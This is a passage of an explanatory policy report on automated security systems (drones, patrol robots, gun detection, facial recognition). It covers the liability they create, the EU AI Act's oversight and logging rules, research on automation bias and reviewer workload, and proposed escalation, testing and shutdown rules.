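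Lawmakers have also encouraged the school drones. Florida and Georgia each approved about $550,000 for their pilot programmes, Blad reports. In May 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives said that schools should be able to spend some federal safety grants on "non-lethal drone systems".

Six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and the Chinese company Unitree, pledged in October 2022 not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so. The pledge has some value because a maker can refuse to supply parts or software to a customer who breaks its terms. But it is voluntary and does not bind other companies. It would not have prevented the killing in Dallas, where police attached explosives to another manufacturer's robot.

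### Blocking, noise, pepper spray and locked doors

Security machines are much more likely to use milder force than to shoot anyone. Heyns warned in his 2014 report that the label "less lethal" can lead officials to stop asking whether they are using the minimum force needed. He also wanted independent experts to test each weapon, along with its sights and instructions, in realistic conditions such as darkness. The setting can matter as much as the weapon. Tear gas, for example, builds up in confined spaces and can start a stampede.

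| Action | Possible legal claim | Main physical danger |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking someone's path | False imprisonment or assault | Collisions and falls |
| Very loud sound | Battery, if it causes injury | Hearing damage |
| Flashing light | Battery, if it causes injury | Seizures, falls on stairs |
| Pepper spray or gel | Battery | Breathing difficulty, eye injury |
| Locking a door | False imprisonment | Being trapped in a fire or with an attacker |

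In American and English civil law, assault means deliberately making someone expect immediate unlawful physical contact, and battery is the contact itself. If a 400-pound patrol robot is used to frighten a trespasser by driving at him, its owner could therefore face an assault claim even if the robot stops before touching him. If the robot rolls towards him because of a steering fault, the claim would probably be for negligence, because nobody intended to threaten him.

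False imprisonment means deliberately confining someone without legal authority. It does not require a cell or any physical contact, but the confinement has to be complete. In the English case *Bird v Jones* (1845), two policemen stopped a man from going forward along a closed-off part of Hammersmith Bridge but left him free to turn back. The court held that they had not imprisoned him. Similarly, a robot that blocks one end of a corridor has not imprisoned a person who can safely leave by the other end, but it has detained him if the corridor is a dead end.

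When a police robot orders someone to stay where he is and he obeys, a court may decide that the police have detained him, even if nothing blocked his way. In that case, the officer using the robot needs the same grounds for suspicion as an officer who stops someone in person.

Automatic locks carry a further risk because they usually confine more than one person. Suppose a shop has 40 customers inside, and its doors lock when facial recognition flags one of them as a suspected thief. Even if the alert is correct, the shop has detained 39 people it does not suspect, and its limited right to hold suspected thieves does not cover them. Locking the doors only from the outside, to keep out a banned customer, does not create this risk because the people inside can still leave.

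## Rules for human review, escalation and shutdown

Limits on force do not determine who must check an alert before anyone acts on it. The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of some security systems from December 2027, but it will probably exclude many others, including gun detectors.

### The ban on live facial recognition

Since February 2025 the Act has banned police from using real-time facial recognition in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. According to *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), from the European Commission, police may use it to:

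- search for missing people and victims of certain serious crimes
- prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine terrorist threat
- find or identify suspects in certain serious crimes.

Even then, police may use it only to confirm the identity of a particular person they are looking for. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, they must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system, though in urgent cases they can register later. A court or an independent authority must also authorise each use in advance.

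London's ordinary deployments would probably break these rules if Britain were still in the EU. Their watchlists go well beyond the three exceptions, and a police officer, not a court, authorises each operation.

This ban does not apply to shops or private guards. The AI Act classes a system that scans customers' faces as "high-risk" and allows it if its maker and deployer meet certain duties. Data protection law may still stop a shop from using one.

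### Which guarding systems count as high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification. A system belongs in this category if it identifies people by comparing their biometric data with a database, without their active involvement. The Commission's draft applies the definition to several security systems:

| System | Remote biometric identification? |
|---|---|
| Ceiling cameras that match passengers' faces with a database | Yes |
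| Face check at a stadium gate, where people step up to the camera | No |
| Software that detects suspicious objects in a station | No |
| Thermal cameras that detect people on railway tracks | No |
| Number-plate recognition | No |
| Software that follows a suspect by clothing and body outline | No |

On this reading, the category excludes the French trial's software, Omnilert's gun detection and Flock's plate readers. Other categories could still cover some guarding systems. Thermal cameras that look for people crossing a border illegally are high-risk, and a language model told to report anyone who looks angry might count as emotion recognition.

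The draft justifies strict rules for biometric identification by the danger of discrimination and a chilling effect. Those are good reasons, but they don't cover the physical danger a false alert can create. The rules will impose more duties on the use of a camera that checks shoppers against a list of banned customers than on the use of a gun detector whose false alert can bring armed police to a school.

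### What the Act will require

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the systems' output and stop them. The article sets no minimum for how many errors a reviewer must catch.

For remote biometric identification, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A recital, which Mishcon de Reya reprints, allows one of them to be the system's operator.

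The reviewers should work separately because a second reviewer who simply agrees with the first catches no additional errors. In London, officers stopped six of the 10 people whom the software wrongly flagged. If a second officer had independently caught the same share of errors as the first, between three and four people would have been stopped. The real benefit would probably be smaller, since two independent reviewers can both mistake a close lookalike for the person sought.

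The two-person rule also has a large exception. EU or national law can waive it for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. Some of the matches most likely to end in an arrest may therefore need only one reviewer.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, to monitor the system, and to keep its logs for at least six months. When police search recorded video for a known suspect's face, they must request authorisation within 48 hours, and they may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on a match.

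For remote biometric identification, the European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs to show at least when the system was in use, which database it searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. A store could comply without recording what staff did next, such as whether they ejected the customer, which was one of the gaps in Rite Aid's records.

### What applies in December 2026

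The oversight, logging and deployer duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Ban on live facial recognition by police, with exceptions | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for systems on the list of high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
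| Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards by then.

The duties apply to older privately owned systems only if their design changes significantly after the start date. A shop that installs facial recognition in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years, which gives it a reason to buy early.

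### Washington State's law and its licensed guards

Washington State has had a narrower law on facial recognition since 2021, which covers state and local agencies but not shops. Agencies must test the technology in operational conditions before they deploy it. When they use it for decisions with legal effects, a trained person with the authority to change those decisions must review them. Live identification generally requires a warrant, with exceptions for emergencies and for court-approved searches for missing people.

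The same state licenses private guards, who must pass a background check and complete at least eight hours of training before their first assignment. The state can also revoke their licence. Software that takes over a guard's monitoring needs no such licence. Eight hours of training does not prove that a guard has good judgement, but a bad guard makes mistakes at only one site at a time. Faulty software can repeat the same mistake at every site that uses it, which is a reason to test it at least as carefully as the guard.

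### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

In experiments, people sometimes abandon a correct answer because a machine gives a different one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI suggestion and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong suggestion at a rate of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. The experiment did not test whether people overlook what a machine fails to flag, which may be the more serious problem in a control room.

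The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct an error when correcting it took extra work. A security company should therefore make it as easy to cancel an alert as to confirm it. If confirming takes one click and cancelling requires a written explanation, tired reviewers will probably confirm alerts they should cancel.

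These experiments may exaggerate the problem for professionals. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The bias was weaker or absent when experts did tasks resembling their real jobs. Guards are also doing their real jobs, though they may have much less time per case than the experts did. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, reports that earlier findings conflict on whether time pressure worsens automation bias.

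Reviewers also have to stay alert when real events are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Baltimore County's reviewers face similar odds, since fewer than 1% of their alerts require a call to the police. If the software detected 90% of guns and reviewers dismissed 30% of those detections, only 63% of guns would lead to a response. Reviewers may dismiss a smaller share, because an alert shows them where to look. Supervisors could measure that share by mixing staged alerts with real ones, much as airports insert artificial threats into X-ray images to test screeners.

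### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, an expert on algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that oversight rules can make matters worse. The final version of his *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 policies. He concluded that people cannot do what the policies require, and that the promise of human review therefore legitimises faulty or controversial systems. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that their form of oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

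One of Green's experiments supports his argument. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Green and Chen (2019) asked people to make pretrial decisions with and without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make the decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

Green's claim about people's abilities is too broad for security alerts, because people can do some kinds of review. The district's reviewers cancelled the Kenwood alert within two minutes, and RATP's staff rejected hundreds of false alerts. Both groups had to judge something visible, such as whether an object was a gun. Predicting what a defendant will do is much harder, and a reviewer can't settle it by looking at the file.

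Human review can make a flawed system seem acceptable. Omnilert, for example, could describe a false alert as normal operation because a person was supposed to catch it. A buyer can guard against this by asking whether the system would still be acceptable if reviewers caught only as many errors as they do in tests.

### How many alerts one person can review

Green has also pointed out that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule", according to Hindi (2025), in *Green*. The basic calculation is simple:

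**review time = number of alerts × time per alert**

Suppose one reviewer gets 300 alerts in an eight-hour shift and spends 60 seconds on each. That takes five hours and leaves three hours free. If the number of alerts doubled, reviewing them would take ten hours, so 120 would still be waiting at the end of the shift. To get through them all, the reviewer would have to work without a break and spend only 48 seconds on each.

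Delays become serious well before that point, because alerts arrive at irregular times. The simple queue formula that showed how gunshot alerts delay patrol cars also works for a reviewer:

| Alerts per shift | Review time | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1 hour 36 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 300 | 5 hours | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 400 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 450 | 7 hours 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
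| 600 | 10 hours | Keeps growing |

A reviewer who must open gun alerts within seconds has to be idle most of the time, which managers may see as waste. Reviewing gun alerts before others would help if there are few of them. If there are many, the site needs more reviewers, fewer cameras or a stricter alert threshold.

### An escalation table

Proving that someone is overseeing a system takes more than a job title. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists the evidence needed: a named reviewer, the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happened.

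The following table turns that list into rules for a site with cameras and guards. The last column names the law or incident that supports a rule. Rules without a supporting law or incident are proposals.

| Response | Who decides | Evidence needed | Time limit | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the video | Software | Any alert | Immediate | Proposal |
| Loudspeaker warning | Reviewer | Someone visible in a closed area | 1 minute | Proposal |
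| Send a guard to look | Reviewer | Something visible that the guard can check | 2 minutes | Proposal |
| Approach someone after a face match | Two reviewers, separately | Both confirm the match | Before anyone approaches | AI Act, Article 14 |
| Call police, no immediate danger | Supervisor | Reviewer's confirmation and a second source, such as a guard | 5 minutes | Chicago settlement: an alert alone does not justify a stop |
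| Call police, apparent gun or attack | One trained reviewer | Weapon or attack clearly visible | 2 minutes | Kenwood: review took two minutes |

Anyone who sees a gun directly should call the police at once. The two-minute review is for people who have seen only the software's picture, as the principal at Kenwood had. If they call the police, they should say that software raised the alarm and whether a reviewer has confirmed it.

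The site also needs rules for unanswered alerts and for cancellations:

| Response | If nobody answers | How a cancellation reaches everyone | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the video | Delete it on the usual date | Reviewer labels the recording a false alert | Proposal |
| Loudspeaker warning | Play nothing | Reviewer tells the person it was a mistake | Proposal |
| Send a guard to look | A second reviewer takes over | Reviewer radios the guard, who repeats the message | Proposal |
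| Approach someone after a face match | Leave the person alone | The match disappears from every phone, and staff apologise to anyone they have approached | AI Act, Article 14, for taking no action; the rest is a proposal |
| Call police, no immediate danger | A guard watches from a distance | Supervisor phones the dispatcher, who confirms that the officers know | Kenwood, for the cancellation |
| Call police, apparent gun or attack | A second control room takes over | "Cancelled" covers the picture on every device, and the reviewer phones the dispatcher | Kenwood, for the cancellation |

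When nobody answers a gun alert, a second control room is a better backup than having the software call the police by itself, though it costs more. If 1% of Baltimore County's 2,000 to 10,000 alerts had gone unanswered, automatic calling would have led to 20 to 100 unchecked police calls in two years. At the district's rate of useful alerts, fewer than one of those calls would have been necessary.

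### Testing before use and publishing the results

A laboratory test cannot show how software will perform with a site's own cameras and lighting. Before the software goes into use, staff should stage the events it is meant to detect, by day and by night. They should also run it for a few weeks without acting on its alerts, to count the false alarms.

A perfect score on a small test proves little. If the software catches every one of *n* staged events, then with 95% confidence:

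**share of events missed < about 3 ÷ n**

After 30 successes, the software could still be missing nearly 10% of such events. It would take about 300 successes to bring that figure down to 1%. This assumes that the staged events resemble real ones, but a guard pretending to be a burglar may be easier to detect than a real burglar. The test should also include a cancelled alert, to check whether everyone who received it learns that it was cancelled, and how long that takes.

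The deployer should regularly publish how many alerts were correct, false, useful or unanswered, how many led to a police call, and how many staged events the system missed. The AI Act does not require this of private deployers. Police who use facial recognition on recorded video will have to send annual reports to regulators, but they may combine several deployments in one report, which could hide poor performance at one site.

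Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must immediately report a serious incident to the provider, and then to the distributor and the authorities. The deployer of a gun detector outside the high-risk categories has no such duty, but should still publish a timeline after any wrongful stop, as Baltimore County did. That timeline made it possible to trace the failure to the missed cancellation.

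### When to switch the system off

Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It gives no numbers, and a manager who has just paid for a system may be slow to find such a reason. Conditions that the site sets in advance are harder to ignore. A site could stop acting on alerts when any of these is true:

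- No trained reviewer is on duty.
- Alerts have waited longer than the time limit for an hour.
- Someone has changed the software, threshold or camera position and nobody has repeated the tests.
- Guards or police have stopped the wrong person and nobody has yet explained why.

These conditions are proposals. Switching off the alerts does not mean switching off the cameras, which can keep recording while guards return to patrolling.

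Article 14 requires a way to halt the system "in a safe state", but which state is safe depends on the machine. A patrol robot should stop where it does not block an exit. An automatic door should let people out even if it no longer lets anyone in.

A failed connection is more dangerous when nobody notices it. If a control room receives no alerts, the site may be quiet or the connection may have failed, so each device should send a signal every minute to show that it still works. If the signals stop, someone should go and look in case a burglar has cut the power, but a site that has dismissed all its guards will have nobody to send.

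### What strict rules cost

The most serious drawback of human review is delay in a real attack. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal reported the alert. A two-minute review before a similar call would make the response a third longer, which could lead to more deaths during a shooting.

Skipping the review would also be dangerous. Without it, Baltimore County's alerts would have sent police to its schools about 3 to 14 times a day, nearly always for false alarms. Each visit would risk officers drawing guns on another student. It could also delay help for other callers, as gunshot alerts did in Chicago. A compromise would be to send a car while the review continues and keep the officers outside until someone confirms the threat. This would recover most of the time lost to the review but still use police time on false alerts.

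A second reviewer around the clock would cost as much as a guard post, $220,000 to $570,000 a year. Baltimore County pays about $870,000 a year for its whole gun detection contract, so a second reviewer would add between a quarter and two thirds to that cost. Several sites could share a control room, but a storm that sets off alerts at all of them would overwhelm its reviewers.

Investigators need logs to find out who approved a false match, but keeping them reduces privacy because six months of records also show where innocent people were. People with access to such records may misuse them, as Flock's customers discovered.
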